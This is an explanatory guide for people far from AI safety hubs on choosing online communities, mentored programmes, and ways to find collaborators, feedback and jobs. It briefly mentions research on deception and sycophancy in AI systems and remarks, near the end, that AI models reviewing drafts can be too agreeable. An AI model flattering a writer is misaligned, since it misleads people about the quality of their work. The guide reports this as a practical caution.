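# Joining online AI safety communities when you live far from a research hub

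## Why people far from the hubs are told to go online

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes technical research, policy, security, and running the organisations that do this work. Technical research that aims to make AI systems do what people intend is often called alignment research. Much of the paid work is in a few cities, especially the San Francisco Bay Area and London.

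Many people who want to work on AI safety cannot move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. They may be caring for a parent, have a partner whose job ties them to one place, be unable to get a visa, or be unable to afford Bay Area rents on a beginner's income. Others could move but would rather not. In about 2023, a job hunter asked on LessWrong, a forum that carries much of the field's writing, whether alignment jobs existed anywhere else. The thread, *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, soon became an argument. One commenter found it strange that anyone could think AI was the most consequential event in human history and still not take part because it meant moving. Another replied that if the problem matters that much, employers should be more willing to hire people who can't relocate. A third had lived unhappily in the Bay Area for a long time and refused to spend what might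 be humanity's last years there.

Employers want a team in one room mostly because of how much shared context the work needs. Someone who can't move gains little by proving them wrong. The usual advice is to look online, in the chat servers, forums and virtual rooms that people can join from anywhere. How much this helps depends on what the person is missing.

### What a hub offers

A research hub is a city or region where many AI safety organisations, shared offices and events are close together. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours lists the main hubs in its guide *Meet people*: the Bay Area; London, Oxford and Cambridge; Washington, DC, especially for US policy; and Boston with neighbouring Cambridge, especially for biological risks. New York, Sydney, Melbourne and Berlin come next. The list also covers hubs for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps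 others most. Many of its members work on risks from AI, but a city can be on the list without having many AI safety employers.

The daily benefits of living in a hub are fairly ordinary. People share an office with staff from other organisations, eat lunch with them, go to evening talks, and get introduced by colleagues to someone who needs a research assistant. In 2025 GovAI, an AI policy nonprofit, tried offering co-working space and networking events in a new London office. Arrangements like this matter because many teams are small, and a researcher on a team of five has few people to ask unless another team works in the same building. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts 31 people at METR, which tests what AI models can do, 19 at Apollo Research, which looks for deception in them, and five or fewer at several other groups.

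Some of what people in the hubs tell each other never reaches the internet. Weronika Zurek began a fellowship in January 2026 to work on bringing people into the field, and expected to find plenty of posts about which skills it lacked. Zurek (2026) reports in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* that the knowledge existed but was scattered. People had not written it down, had kept it in unpublished documents, or had passed it on when they met by chance at EA conferences. Even with a place on a programme inside the field, Zurek had to search hard for it.

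### Where the jobs are

At a recent count, 45 employers on the 80,000 Hours job board had the tag "AI safety & policy". Of these, 22 were also tagged for the US West Coast, 15 for the East Coast, 11 for the UK and six for the rest of Europe; an employer can have several tags. Concordia AI, the only employer on the list with a tag for Asia, was under a different heading.

Sixteen of the 45 employers had the tag "Remote, Global", but twelve of those also had a place tag, and someone in Nairobi or Lima can't tell from the tags how many of an employer's jobs are remote. Only Apart Research, Epoch AI, the Institute for Law & AI and the Safe AI Forum had the remote tag alone. Apart and Epoch had 15 openings between them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies that build the most advanced models, had 95 in safety, policy and security, and none of the three had a remote tag. There are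 exceptions, such as an OpenAI security engineering job on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board in August 2026 that was open to remote workers as well as to people in four US cities.

Counts by city are harder to find. A commenter on *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF* filtered the 80,000 Hours job board and found 112 roles in AI safety and policy, more than half of them in San Francisco. More recently, the *Jobs* page of AISafety.com, a site that collects resources for people entering the field, had about 60 AI-related listings dated between 20 February and 6 March 2026.

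| Place | LessWrong thread, about 2023 | AISafety.com *Jobs*, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco / Bay Area | 61 (54%) | 20 (33%) |
| London | 16 (14%) | 8 (13%) |
| Washington, DC | in "elsewhere" | 5 (8%) |
| Elsewhere | 35 (31%), including remote | 14 (23%) |
| Remote | in "elsewhere" | 13 (22%) |

(In the 2026 column, a job on offer both in the Bay Area and in another city counts as Bay Area, and a job that people can do remotely counts as remote.)

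The Bay Area's share looks much smaller in 2026, but this is weak evidence that the field is dispersing, because the two columns measure different things. The older figure counts every role open on the day, and large companies can keep posts open for months. The newer one counts new listings over two weeks, including some courses, fellowships and grants. Seven of the 20 Bay Area listings came from one employer, the Center for AI Safety, so the share would have been even lower if it had posted less in those two weeks.

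Only seven of the 13 listings in the remote row were positions open to people anywhere in the world. Four of the others were calls for funding applications, and two were open only to people in the United States. The seven were in operations, research and policy. None asked for software engineering, and one was a fellowship for beginners. The "elsewhere" row included three posts at German universities, two at the research organisation LawZero in Montreal, two fellowships in Chicago, and single openings in places such as Zurich, Paris and Tel Aviv. A person far from the Bay Area may live quite near one of these.

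A few large employers account for a large share of the postings in all such counts. Zurek analysed 3,654 postings that 80,000 Hours carried between March 2023 and March 2026, from 540 organisations. Anthropic accounted for 253 and the UK government's AI Security Institute for 215, together about one in eight. Anthropic hires mostly in the Bay Area, and the institute mostly in London. London's pull is also getting stronger. *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic and OpenAI were taking record amounts of office space there, and that the boom was squeezing local start-ups.

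Employers who accept remote staff often still prefer people near a hub. When 80,000 Hours advertised for a recruiter in 2026, it preferred candidates in London, the Bay Area or Washington. It was open to remote candidates whose working day overlapped with British or American hours, which would be harder to manage from Auckland than from Lagos. It offered £84,000–109,000 in London and £72,000–94,000 to remote staff outside the United States, about 14% less, though that may be an excellent salary in a city with low living costs.

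Local groups exist in many more places than AI safety jobs do. More than 100 AI safety groups now meet in person around the world, some of them in the hubs, and there are also hundreds of EA groups. A local group can provide company and regular discussion, but there is seldom an AI safety employer nearby.

### How the advice took shape

The advice to seek out other people in the field goes back at least to Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), a long guide for people not yet working on the problem. Rogers-Smith had noticed that newcomers who began spending time in alignment communities "seem to start doing much better stuff", but found this hard to explain. They may have received support or mentoring, picked up implicit knowledge, become more motivated, or heard of opportunities they would otherwise have missed.

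This is one person's impression, and the newcomers who seek out company may be the ones who were going to improve anyway. But Rogers-Smith also distinguished the conversation from the place, which people tend to confuse. The guide recommends being somewhere like Berkeley or, to a lesser extent, Oxford, New York or London, but says the main thing is talking regularly with alignment people, which "can be done anywhere but is easier in some places than others".

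The case for going online depends on that distinction. If newcomers improve because they talk every week with people who know the subject, a video call or a busy chat channel can provide a good part of the benefit. If they improve because of what they overhear, or because a senior colleague glances at their screen, they will gain much less online. Rogers-Smith's reasons include some of each. News of an opportunity can be sent in a message, but implicit knowledge mostly can't.

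The field has changed a good deal since then. In *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), a contractor who mapped the field for the training organisation MATS Research that spring called the guide "a blast from the past", from a time when hardly any jobs existed. The charity 80,000 Hours posted an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, according to its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*. Its job board has since moved further towards AI and no longer takes mid-career or senior roles in global health, animal welfare or climate change (*Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board*, 2026).

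80,000 Hours currently lists several other options ahead of online communities. Its top recommendation is to attend an Effective Altruism Global conference, usually in London or San Francisco, with travel grants available. Smaller conferences in the same family have taken place virtually and in cities including Santiago, Warsaw, Jaipur, Manila and Abuja. The charity then suggests local groups, followed by a visit to a hub, which it concedes "isn't practical for everyone", and then online courses with guided discussion. It covers building an online presence after these, and its top picks for doing so are the Effective Altruism Forum and the AI Alignment Slack, a chat workspace with thousands of members interested in risks from AI.

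For a person who cannot travel and has no group nearby, going online is the only option left. It is also the cheapest and quickest to try. AISafety.com includes online communities in its directory, under the heading *In-person AI safety communities*. It ranks the AI Alignment Slack as the largest place for live online conversation about AI safety, and recommends joining a few groups rather than one. 80,000 Hours adds that newcomers have to take some initiative to become visible, for instance by writing a useful post or starting a discussion in a Slack channel. People in a workspace of thousands do not notice a silent member the way they would notice a new face in an office.

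### Collaborators, feedback and job leads

"Join a community" is loose advice, because people who follow it want different things from one.

Some people want collaborators for a project. Collaborators need roughly matching interests and skills, and enough free hours in the same weeks. Seniority matters less, so two beginners who want to reproduce the same paper can be a very good match, even if neither knows anyone important.

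Feedback, by contrast, has to come from someone who knows more, or at least knows something different, and is willing to read a draft or question a plan. Such people are scarce everywhere. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that a shortage of senior researchers able to mentor and supervise juniors was holding organisations back. Online, a newcomer competes for the attention of the same few people, without the advantage of sitting near them. The acknowledgements in Rogers-Smith's guide give some idea of how much good connections help, since they list twelve people who gave feedback, several of them well-known alignment researchers. Few people working alone in a distant city could get feedback from even three people on a first piece of writing.

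Online communities are more useful for finding jobs that employers do not advertise. Anyone can read a job board from anywhere, so for advertised posts a community adds little beyond a reminder. Zurek cautions that organisations fill many positions in closed rounds with no public posting, and expects leadership and senior posts to be the most under-represented on the board. 80,000 Hours likewise often hears from employers who would love to hire very experienced people but may not advertise for them. People hear about these openings, and are recommended for them, by word of mouth, so they need to be known to someone already.

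A space can be good for one of these purposes and poor for another. A server with thousands of members may list a dozen new job openings a week but have nobody free to read a four-page draft. A reading group of six may never hear about those jobs, but its members may have time to go through the draft line by line.

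## Choosing which communities to join

The easiest place to compare groups is the AISafety.com directory, *Communities*. It began as a shared document maintained by volunteers at Alignment Ecosystem Development, a group that builds websites and lists for the field. In *A living document of AI safety communities*, the pseudonymous organiser plex asked readers to add missing groups and improve the descriptions, many of which were incomplete or out of date. LessWrong's moderators at first kept the announcement, *AISafety.community*, off the front page because they doubted that anyone would maintain such a list. Alignment Ecosystem Development (2024) paid for most of its own work before asking for donations so that some volunteers could go full-time.

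The moderators' worry was reasonable, but the list has survived and is now part of AISafety.com. The site's *About us* page lists one full-time and one part-time employee, more than 30 volunteers and about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Anyone can suggest a group. The maintainers plan to go through all the communities every three months, so an entry can be up to three months out of date even when they keep to schedule.

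Each entry in the directory has a short description, the platform, one of four activity labels, and a note on whether AI safety is the group's main focus or only part of it. Few entries give the number of members or the hours when members are active. In early 2026 the directory had 218 entries, and 64 of them are counted as online groups here because they had no "Local" tag. AI safety was only a partial focus for 20 of the 64.

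| Platform | Very active | Active | Semi-active | Inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 11 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 32 |
| Slack | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Telegram | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Facebook | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Forums and Reddit | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Gather and other | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **All** | **23** | **20** | **12** | **9** | **64** |

(The table leaves out groups that combine a chat server with local chapters, such as the campaign group PauseAI. One of the inactive Slack groups also used Gather.)

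About a third of the online groups were semi-active or inactive. Some of the inactive ones formed around a single event, such as the AI Alignment Awards contest, and had little reason to continue afterward. The directory doesn't define its activity labels. A busy server may also not suit a reader's needs. Two of the "very active" Discord servers belong to the YouTube channels Doom Debates and Rational Animations. They may be good places to meet people, but someone who needs a research plan checked should probably look elsewhere.

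AISafety.com's advice to join a few groups makes sense because most are free and quick to try. Three of the best known offer very different things.

### The AI Alignment Slack

The AI Alignment Slack is the general meeting place. It has channels for broad topics, particular research fields and local groups, so a newcomer can ask a basic question in one and look for people in their country in another. Members also share events and resources, and Linda Linsefors, who keeps a long page of links for the field, notes that many job openings appear in the #opportunities channel. The AISafety.com home page, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, links to the Slack.

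It is less clear who looks after the workspace. It used to belong to AI Safety Support, an Australian charity that coached newcomers and sent out a newsletter. The charity ran out of money while waiting for a grant decision, and its head, JJ Hepburn, was burnt out. In *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, Hepburn announced an indefinite pause but saw no need to close the Slack. Hepburn wrote that moderating it had not been much of a burden, though "it could be better", and that it would be good if someone else took it over. AISafety.com and 80,000 Hours both recommend the Slack, but neither names its present owner.

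The Slack suits people who don't yet know which part of the field they want to work in, or who want to hear about things early. Like any group of its size, it works less well for anyone who needs regular attention from the same few people.

### EleutherAI's Discord server

EleutherAI is a non-profit research institute that coordinates almost entirely on a public Discord server. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a server for people who wanted to build an open copy of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. It became a non-profit in 2023. EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. Its safety work includes safeguards for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, and studies of deception and sycophancy in AI systems.

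The community around the staff is larger, though still much smaller than the AI Alignment Slack. EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* reports more than 200 monthly active members and more than 150 community researchers, in over 30 countries. The Slack's thousands include all members, many of whom may never post, so the gap in daily conversation could be much smaller than the totals suggest.

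Anyone can join EleutherAI's server, and nearly all the channels are open from the first day. Staff, volunteers and researchers from other institutions talk in the same place, which is unusual and very useful to someone with no colleagues nearby. But the institute says that its community "specifically caters to researchers", and it asks people who come to learn about AI research to mostly observe. The *Eleuther FAQ* recommends that newcomers read the rules, find out who is working on what, and then introduce themselves or message the leader of a project that interests them. It sends beginners who want to study machine learning to a channel that links to more beginner-friendly servers, such as the one for the fast.ai course.

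People who can already run experiments or fix bugs in other people's code will probably get more from EleutherAI's server than from any general group. Beginners can still learn by reading along, since people at home rarely get to watch researchers discuss unfinished work. EleutherAI also runs a five-week online programme each summer for people with little research experience, which is a better starting point for them than posting questions in the research channels.

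### EA Gather Town

EA Gather Town is mostly for working alongside other people. It runs on Gather, where users move an avatar around a map and talk by video to whoever is near. An organiser called Sasha opened it in April 2022, hoping people could work together there at any hour and get to know each other, "perhaps like a neverending EAGx" (EAGx is a series of effective altruism conferences). Sasha's *EA coworking/lounge space on gather.town* reports that at most six people were online at once in the early days. The space later had room for 60, and was usually busiest during the European working day.

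EA Gather Town is a virtual space open to anyone interested in effective altruism, including people who work on AI safety. Visitors sit at a group of desks with their microphones off and follow a shared timer, then chat in the breaks. White vases mark the areas where people are happy for a stranger to start a conversation, and a separate area is set aside for those who don't want to be disturbed. EA Gather Town lists six volunteer stewards: two in Singapore, two in the United States, one in France and one in Australia. Newcomers can ask for a tour, and a shared document helps them find someone to check in with about their goals.

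EA Gather Town has become more precarious. Gather (2025) ended its free tier on 15 September 2025 and set the price at $15 per user per month, or $12 if paid annually. The volunteers kept the space open and free to individual visitors. On 28 December 2025, Sasha commented on Mulchandani's *Some reflections on creating an Effective Coworking Discord Server* (2025) that "there's still people around". The directory's 30 March 2026 update, also called *Communities*, labelled the space semi-active.

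A newcomer should visit the space at the hour they would use it before making it part of their week. The invitation link expires every 30 days, so a dead link doesn't mean that the space has closed. Newcomers can ask for a new link on the organisers' Discord server or in their channel in the Slack of EA Anywhere, an online effective altruism group.

EA Gather Town suits people who have work to do but struggle to do it alone. They may meet collaborators there, but they can't count on finding anyone who knows their research area.

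### Smaller groups

Many other groups in the directory are narrower, and a narrow group can be easier to join because everyone already has something in common. The Mech Interp Discord is for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a neural network. Its members hold reading groups and regular project check-ins. Other groups are for lawyers, or for people who use mathematical proof to verify that software is safe.

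Groups also form around a language. Sécurité de l'IA is a very active French-language Discord server, and Altruismo Eficaz y Racionalidad is a Slack for Spanish speakers. Six of the seven Telegram groups in the table are in Russian. Groups like these can help people who read research in English easily but find it tiring to argue in English. Regional networks such as the European Network for AI Safety are better than global servers at telling members about nearby events.

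Some communities restrict who can join. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, has a very active, invitation-only Slack for course participants and facilitators. Some research groups also have private servers. A commenter in *What are all the AI Alignment and AI Safety Communication* suggests contacting someone in such a group and showing interest in its research.

People who can't find a suitable group can start a small one. Mulchandani set up a Discord server so that friends at the University of Bath could keep studying together over the holidays, and students from several other British universities joined. Members work for 50 minutes, rest for about ten, and post to-do lists in a channel, where they tick off tasks. *Join ASAP AI Safety Accountability Programme*, a call for people who wanted to report their progress to one another, proposed splitting into smaller groups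 if more than about six people joined, because people tend to feel less accountable in larger groups.

### What to check before settling in

The first thing to consider when choosing a community is its purpose. AISafety.info's *Join a community* sorts online groups into those that offer general support, those built around one activity such as volunteering or protest, and those for detailed discussion of strategy and research. Someone looking for a co-author may struggle to find one in a general support group, however friendly it is.

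The level of the conversation matters nearly as much. Some groups state theirs. On Facebook, for example, AI Safety Discussion is mainly for people with experience in machine learning or some knowledge of AI safety, and a separate group is open to everyone else. If a group doesn't state its level, an hour of reading old messages is usually enough to judge it. A newcomer who understands about half of what people write is probably in a good place to learn.

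The same hour of reading shows how active the group is, more reliably than the directory's label does. It helps to check the channel the newcomer would post in, since a server's news channel can be busy while its project-help channel is silent. If the last five questions from strangers got no reply, the next one probably won't either. A single unanswered question is weak evidence, because it may have been vague or badly timed.

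Time zones matter most for live activities. A forum post can wait overnight for an answer, but a reading group that meets at four in the morning is impractical for anyone with a job. Time differences are less of a problem in a chat server, though replies can arrive after the conversation has moved on.

Newcomers rarely consider whether a community's old messages will stay available. On Slack's free plan, members lose access to messages after 90 days, including careful answers from senior researchers. Scrolling back in a busy channel shows whether a workspace has this limit. If it does, members can copy anything valuable into their own notes. Longer work is better posted on a forum such as LessWrong, where strangers can still find it years later.

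Good moderation is hard to see from outside, but its signs include written rules, named moderators, and the quick removal of adverts and insults. EA Gather Town and EleutherAI both publish norms for newcomers. Moderation matters more to people far from a hub because they have less chance to get over a rude reply by talking in person with friends from the field.

A newcomer can usually tell within a month that they chose the wrong community. The directory entry may describe an event that has ended, or the invitation may no longer work. More often, the group is active but doesn't suit them. They read a lot, never find a reason to post, and couldn't name one member who would recognise them. Leaving quietly and trying another group is better than continuing to read out of duty.

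### An invented example: six hours a week in Nairobi

A hypothetical software engineer in Nairobi has a full-time job and six free hours a week, has trained a few small models, and wants to work on interpretability. The groups in this example are real.

The engineer picks the AI Alignment Slack as a general group and gives it one hour a week, enough to post an introduction, mute most of the channels, and keep up with two or three. The specialist group is the Mech Interp Discord, which gets three and a half hours, mostly for a reading group and a small project. EleutherAI's server would be the obvious alternative, but the engineer has little to offer its researchers yet and would mainly be reading. The remaining hour and a half goes to AI Safety East Africa, which trains students, professionals and policymakers. The directory lists it as active and local, so the engineer first writes to ask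 whether it has any activities in Nairobi or online.

Most of this has to fit between 18:00 and 21:00 in Nairobi, which in winter is 15:00 to 18:00 in London and 07:00 to 10:00 in San Francisco. Londoners are still at work and easy to reach then, while people in California are having breakfast or starting their day. Kenya doesn't change its clocks, so in summer the same hours fall an hour later in both cities. A call at 17:00 in San Francisco is impractical all year because it is 03:00 or 04:00 in Nairobi.

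The engineer would need to visit EA Gather Town at a different time, because 18:00 in Nairobi is 23:00 in Singapore, where two of the stewards live. In 2025 Sasha was usually in Gather Town on weekdays from about 06:00 to 14:00 Nairobi time, so the engineer could try an hour before work.

After four weeks, the engineer checks which communities replied. If the Mech Interp reading group meets at an hour the engineer can't make, its project channels may still be worth keeping, and the engineer can join live discussions in a group on European time instead. If AI Safety East Africa is quiet, the engineer could try AI Safety South Africa, which the directory lists as very active and which is only an hour behind Nairobi. It runs courses and events, as well as a shared workspace in Cape Town, and the engineer could ask which of these are open to people online.

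## Finding collaborators, feedback and job leads

Many people join a server, read it for a few months and get nothing else from it. Those who ask for help are more likely to get it if they ask for something specific and have already done a small piece of work that others can see.

### Starting with someone else's project

A newcomer who wants collaborators should read a project channel for a week or two before writing much. They can learn from old messages who makes the decisions, what the project lacks and which ideas the group has already tried. They should then help with work already under way, for example by fixing a bug or rerunning an experiment. This tests, with little commitment from either side, whether the team answers questions and the newcomer finishes things.

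Proposing a project comes later, and it goes better with a first result. It takes time to judge a stranger's idea, but a graph from a weekend's experiment gives people something specific to discuss. A good invitation also limits the request. It includes a short summary, the results so far, the remaining tasks, an estimate of the hours and a definite place on the author list. "Could you run these two experiments and write them up? I think it would take 20 hours, and you'd be third author" is much easier to answer than "Does anyone want to collaborate?"

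The project listings in EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* are good examples to follow. One of the 2026 projects studied whether AI models sometimes reach right answers for wrong reasons. Its listing included the number of people needed (three to ten), the time commitment (six hours a week), seven tasks and the expected products. It also included ways to prepare, such as writing three reasoning problems and trying a model on five simple ones. With these details, a reader could tell within minutes whether they had the time and skills to take part.

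### How projects grow at EleutherAI

*EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes how a project develops on the institute's Discord server. Typically, a member reads a new paper, has a question about it and runs the first experiments alone. If other people get interested, the member recruits volunteers. Once the project has a clear scope, it may get its own channel, and the team can ask for time on EleutherAI's shared computers. Other members drop in to see how the work is going, and some help solve a problem.

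Nearly all of this happens in writing rather than on video calls, so someone in Jakarta can read in the morning what people in Boston decided overnight. Phang and colleagues report that people with little computer science background and no research experience became core contributors, or even led projects, within weeks. These are anecdotes from people who helped run the server, and who don't say how many newcomers tried and gave up.

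EleutherAI's overall record is good. In its second retrospective, it counted 28 papers and 10 released codebases in 18 months, though other organisations led some of the papers and EleutherAI had only a minor role in at least one. By then, three groups of members had left to start their own organisations, including Conjecture, an alignment company run by two of EleutherAI's founders. More than twenty regular contributors had moved into full-time research.

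Volunteers often drift away, though. Phang and colleagues found that people who were enthusiastic at the start did less over time, delivered late or never delivered. When EleutherAI became a non-profit, it said that most contributors couldn't keep up cutting-edge research on top of a 40-hour working week. The first sign of trouble in a project may be a small missed task, followed by silence. Short tasks with deadlines help because the team notices a missed one within days and can find someone else.

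Working in public also lets others take an idea and publish it first. EleutherAI's members have sometimes cited their old tweets and blog posts to show that they had an idea earlier, but this didn't always settle the dispute. It is still worth spending an hour on a dated write-up of early results.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), an influential interpretability paper, came partly out of EleutherAI. It addresses the problem that a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers trained a small second network to rebuild the model's internal activity from a larger set of features, with a penalty for using many features at once. In an automated test, these features were generally easier to interpret than single neurons or the output of older statistical methods,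 although this advantage nearly disappeared by the model's last layer. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) published the work under the same title at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

All three lead authors gave EleutherAI as an affiliation, and the team got its computing through the institute. They didn't need a company's budget because they mainly studied models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, which are tiny by commercial standards. But they also had help from elsewhere. Cunningham was affiliated with MATS, a mentored programme that meets in person, and Ewart with the Bristol AI Safety Centre. Lee Sharkey of Apollo Research, whose earlier work they built on, was a co-author. The case shows that an online community can support a serious project, but it is weaker evidence that strangers could have done the same with only a Discord channel.

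### Programmes that supply a team

People with no contacts can apply to a mentored programme, which is a fixed-length course or project that puts them in a group or under an experienced researcher. Several are online and part-time.

AI Safety Camp's 2024 edition had 130 participants in 26 projects, an average of five people per project. Project leads don't have to be established experts. SPAR pairs people with mentors for three months of remote research, usually at 5–20 hours a week, and does not require research experience. In autumn 2025 it had 309 participants in 55 countries, according to Kairos, the nonprofit that runs it.

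Apart Research asks for much less time at first. Its weekend hackathons give teams 48 hours to produce a research report. The most promising teams go on to a four-to-six-week "Studio", and some then join a fellowship of four to six months. EleutherAI's five-week summer programme falls in between.

Demand for places has grown quickly. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people. Most applicants will therefore need another plan. In *Creating a Discord server for Mechanistic Interpretability Projects*, an organiser invited people who hadn't got into AI Safety Camp to form their own teams. At the camp, 46 people had made the same interpretability project their first choice, and too few others had proposed projects. People involved said EleutherAI's existing server was good for keeping up with the field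 but not for running small projects. Someone who can write a sound project plan may do better applying to lead a camp project than competing to join one.

The programmes have published some results:

| Programme | Outcome | How they counted |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, three online camps | 8 of 101 participants plausibly changed career towards AI safety because of the camp | Outside evaluators checked publication histories |
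| All programmes run by Kairos, including SPAR | About 80 people in full-time AI safety jobs | An AI agent searched for past participants, and staff checked each match |
| Apart Research, to November 2025 | 30 job placements and 22 peer-reviewed papers, from over 5,000 hackathon participants and 105 fellows | Apart's own tracking, with limited data on people at local sites |
| EleutherAI's summer programme, 2025 | 99 of 142 participants still active at the end, and at least four workshop papers | The organisers' own count |

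The AI Safety Camp figure comes from Holton and Yagudin's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (2024), the most careful of these studies. They found that 21 of the 101 people had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before. Eight of those 21 had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field. Overall, they estimated that 5–10% of participants become AI safety researchers who otherwise wouldn't have. The camp's organisers commissioned the study, and Yagudin had been a participant, although Holton investigated independently.

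Holton and Yagudin also surveyed past participants, but only about a tenth answered. The typical respondent had been in touch with five people from the camp since it ended. Sociable people may have been more likely to reply, but five contacts would be a very good result for someone who started with none.

The other figures need more caution. The 80 people Kairos counts include some from its university groups and in-person workshops. Kairos considers short in-person workshops the best way it knows to move people who already understand the field into full-time work. Apart's 30 placements are well under 1% of its participants, but most participants spent only one weekend with it, so the 105 fellows may be a fairer comparison. None of the programmes compared its participants with similar people it had turned away, and some participants would surely have entered the field without help.

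EleutherAI's summer programme got more than 500 applications, though its organisers had expected about 100. In its 2026 retrospective, EleutherAI reports that two of the 12 projects stopped after the first week, and that most of the participants who published had never done so before. One participant, a physicist, went straight on to a MATS fellowship and thought the programme had made them look like a more serious candidate. But three of the four listed papers were about piano music, audio compression and how AI models understand space in images, while the fourth was about reducing false statements by language models. The programme seems to be a good way to learn research, but people who want experience in AI safety should check each project's topic before applying.

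### Getting useful feedback

Senior researchers have little time, so what a newcomer sends them matters. In the comments on *So You Want to Contribute to AI Governance Research* (Anaeli V., 2026), Aaron Scher, who was reading applications for AI governance research jobs, said that when junior people ask about a project idea, it is usually too vague to judge, and they have usually spent less than half an hour on it. Scher suggested first spending a couple of hours surveying earlier work, writing a detailed plan and testing whether the riskiest part could work. Scher wondered whether this was asking too much, but thought the steps useful even if nobody else reads the plan.

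A draft of one or two pages is enough to ask for feedback. It should open with a question narrow enough to answer in a few lines, such as "Would this experiment convince you that the model isn't just guessing?" People who ask "Any thoughts?" tend to get compliments or nothing. It also helps to include the reasoning behind the plan, even the embarrassing parts. In *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, George ("gw") points out that a more experienced person can only correct a bad assumption if they can see it.

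People who want to test a research direction quickly could also try a hackathon. Scher recommended Apart's because a newcomer loses a weekend rather than several weeks if the idea turns out to be poor.

Peers are a more realistic source of regular feedback than senior researchers. A group of three to five people can swap drafts every fortnight, and each member only has to read a few pages. But the members need something in common. The AI Safety Accountability Programme asked its members to post an update in a shared Slack channel about every two weeks, and offered optional weekly calls. Its founder later judged it mostly unsuccessful. Members had no single course or piece of software to gather around, and the founder had designed the group from the top down instead of letting it develop around what members did. A new group would probably do better if its members had just finished the same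 course or were working towards the same deadline.

Even with progress reports, someone can spend three months meeting every target on a project that was never going to work. Members should read each other's plans and drafts as well as asking whether the week's tasks are done.

AI models can now do much of the early reviewing. They can check code and algebra, find related papers, point out a missing comparison and explain an unfamiliar method, at any hour and in many languages. George's guide, from about 2024, already recommended them to researchers who had no mentor and needed to know whether their slow progress was normal, and models have improved greatly since then. It makes sense to ask a model first, so that a human reader can spend their half-hour on what the model couldn't settle. Models can be too agreeable, so asking for the strongest objection to a draft is more useful than asking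 whether it is good.

A researcher who comments on two or three of a newcomer's drafts may be able to help in ways a model can't. They may be able to tell the newcomer what another team is doing but hasn't published, and whether that team would have any use for the newcomer's result. They may also be able to recommend the newcomer to an employer, having seen how they work.

Feedback that never changes a newcomer's plan isn't helping. Constant praise usually means the readers are too polite or know too little about the subject. If nobody replies, the newcomer should shorten the draft, narrow the question and try a different channel before concluding that the idea is bad.

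### Finding job leads

Publicly advertised AI safety openings are the easiest job leads to find. George used the 80,000 Hours job board and LessWrong, and believes that these and postings in Slack workspaces cover most of them. Checking these sources once or twice a week is enough for most people.

George found an employer, the research organisation Timaeus, through LessWrong, and started work there before attending any effective altruism conference. Before that, George had spent months feeling stressed, confused and lonely, with nobody in the field to ask. George later learned that a post on a personal website had counted for a lot in the hiring decision. But George also had a doctorate in mathematics, a couple of years as a software engineer and a fellowship, so most beginners shouldn't expect one blog post to help them as much.

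For people who want to work with a particular team, *So you want to work on technical AI safety* recommends choosing a small open problem close to that team's research, getting some results and emailing the team to discuss them. George thinks doing this at all puts someone well ahead of the average candidate. If the team doesn't reply, the applicant still has a project to show others.

Research results are less useful to people in design, operations or recruitment. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes starting with volunteer work instead. Marais, a freelance web designer, interviewed users of AISafety.com and redesigned its events page, then rebuilt another organisation's website. Marais also took a short course and went to a conference in London. After six months of treating paid work as a side project, Marais had promising leads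 but no confirmed contract.

Advisers had repeatedly told Marais to write in public, but Marais doubted this was a good use of most people's time. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, agreed with Marais in a comment. West thought applicants should instead show good results in the kind of work they want to be paid for, which seldom involves writing. An operations specialist, for example, might do better to organise a small online conference than to write essays about AI risk.

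Volunteers should agree in advance on an end date and something they can show employers. Marais had heard rumours of exploitation, and unpaid work is a risk in any field where people care about the cause and feel they must prove their commitment. Another commenter worried that the field selects for people who can afford a long period of uncertainty. That may be especially hard on people in low-wage countries, who can't live on savings for half a year while they build a portfolio.

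Sometimes the work turns out to be unnecessary. Anaeli V., who had a background in policy and international relations, followed the common advice to find a project that needs doing and start on it. After reading fellowship project lists and talking to several experts, Anaeli V. chose a question about AI and biosecurity governance. Anaeli V. mapped the regulations and planned the research, then discovered that someone at another organisation was already working on nearly the same topic. That work wasn't public, and none of the experts had known about it. The experts were willing to help, but each knew only their own part of the field.

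Scher was less worried about this sort of overlap because two teams often approach the same question differently, and wouldn't hold it against an applicant if someone else had released similar work. That is reassuring for people with results, but Anaeli V. had only done the preparation and didn't think continuing would add much. A similar attempt in global health went better because an organisation there had clear views on how it would use the research. It helps to find a specific person who wants the answer before spending weeks on a topic. Asking several people whether anyone is already working on it will catch some duplication, though it didn't in this case.

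Many more stories like these probably go unpublished. People who get jobs have a reason to write guides, and organisations name their most successful alumni when they ask for donations. Apart Research, for example, describes an IT professional with no AI experience who became a research lead. That person was one of more than 5,000 participants. A commenter on Marais's post noticed the same bias among people already working in the field, who sincerely tell others that it's only a matter of time because every colleague they know applied and got in.

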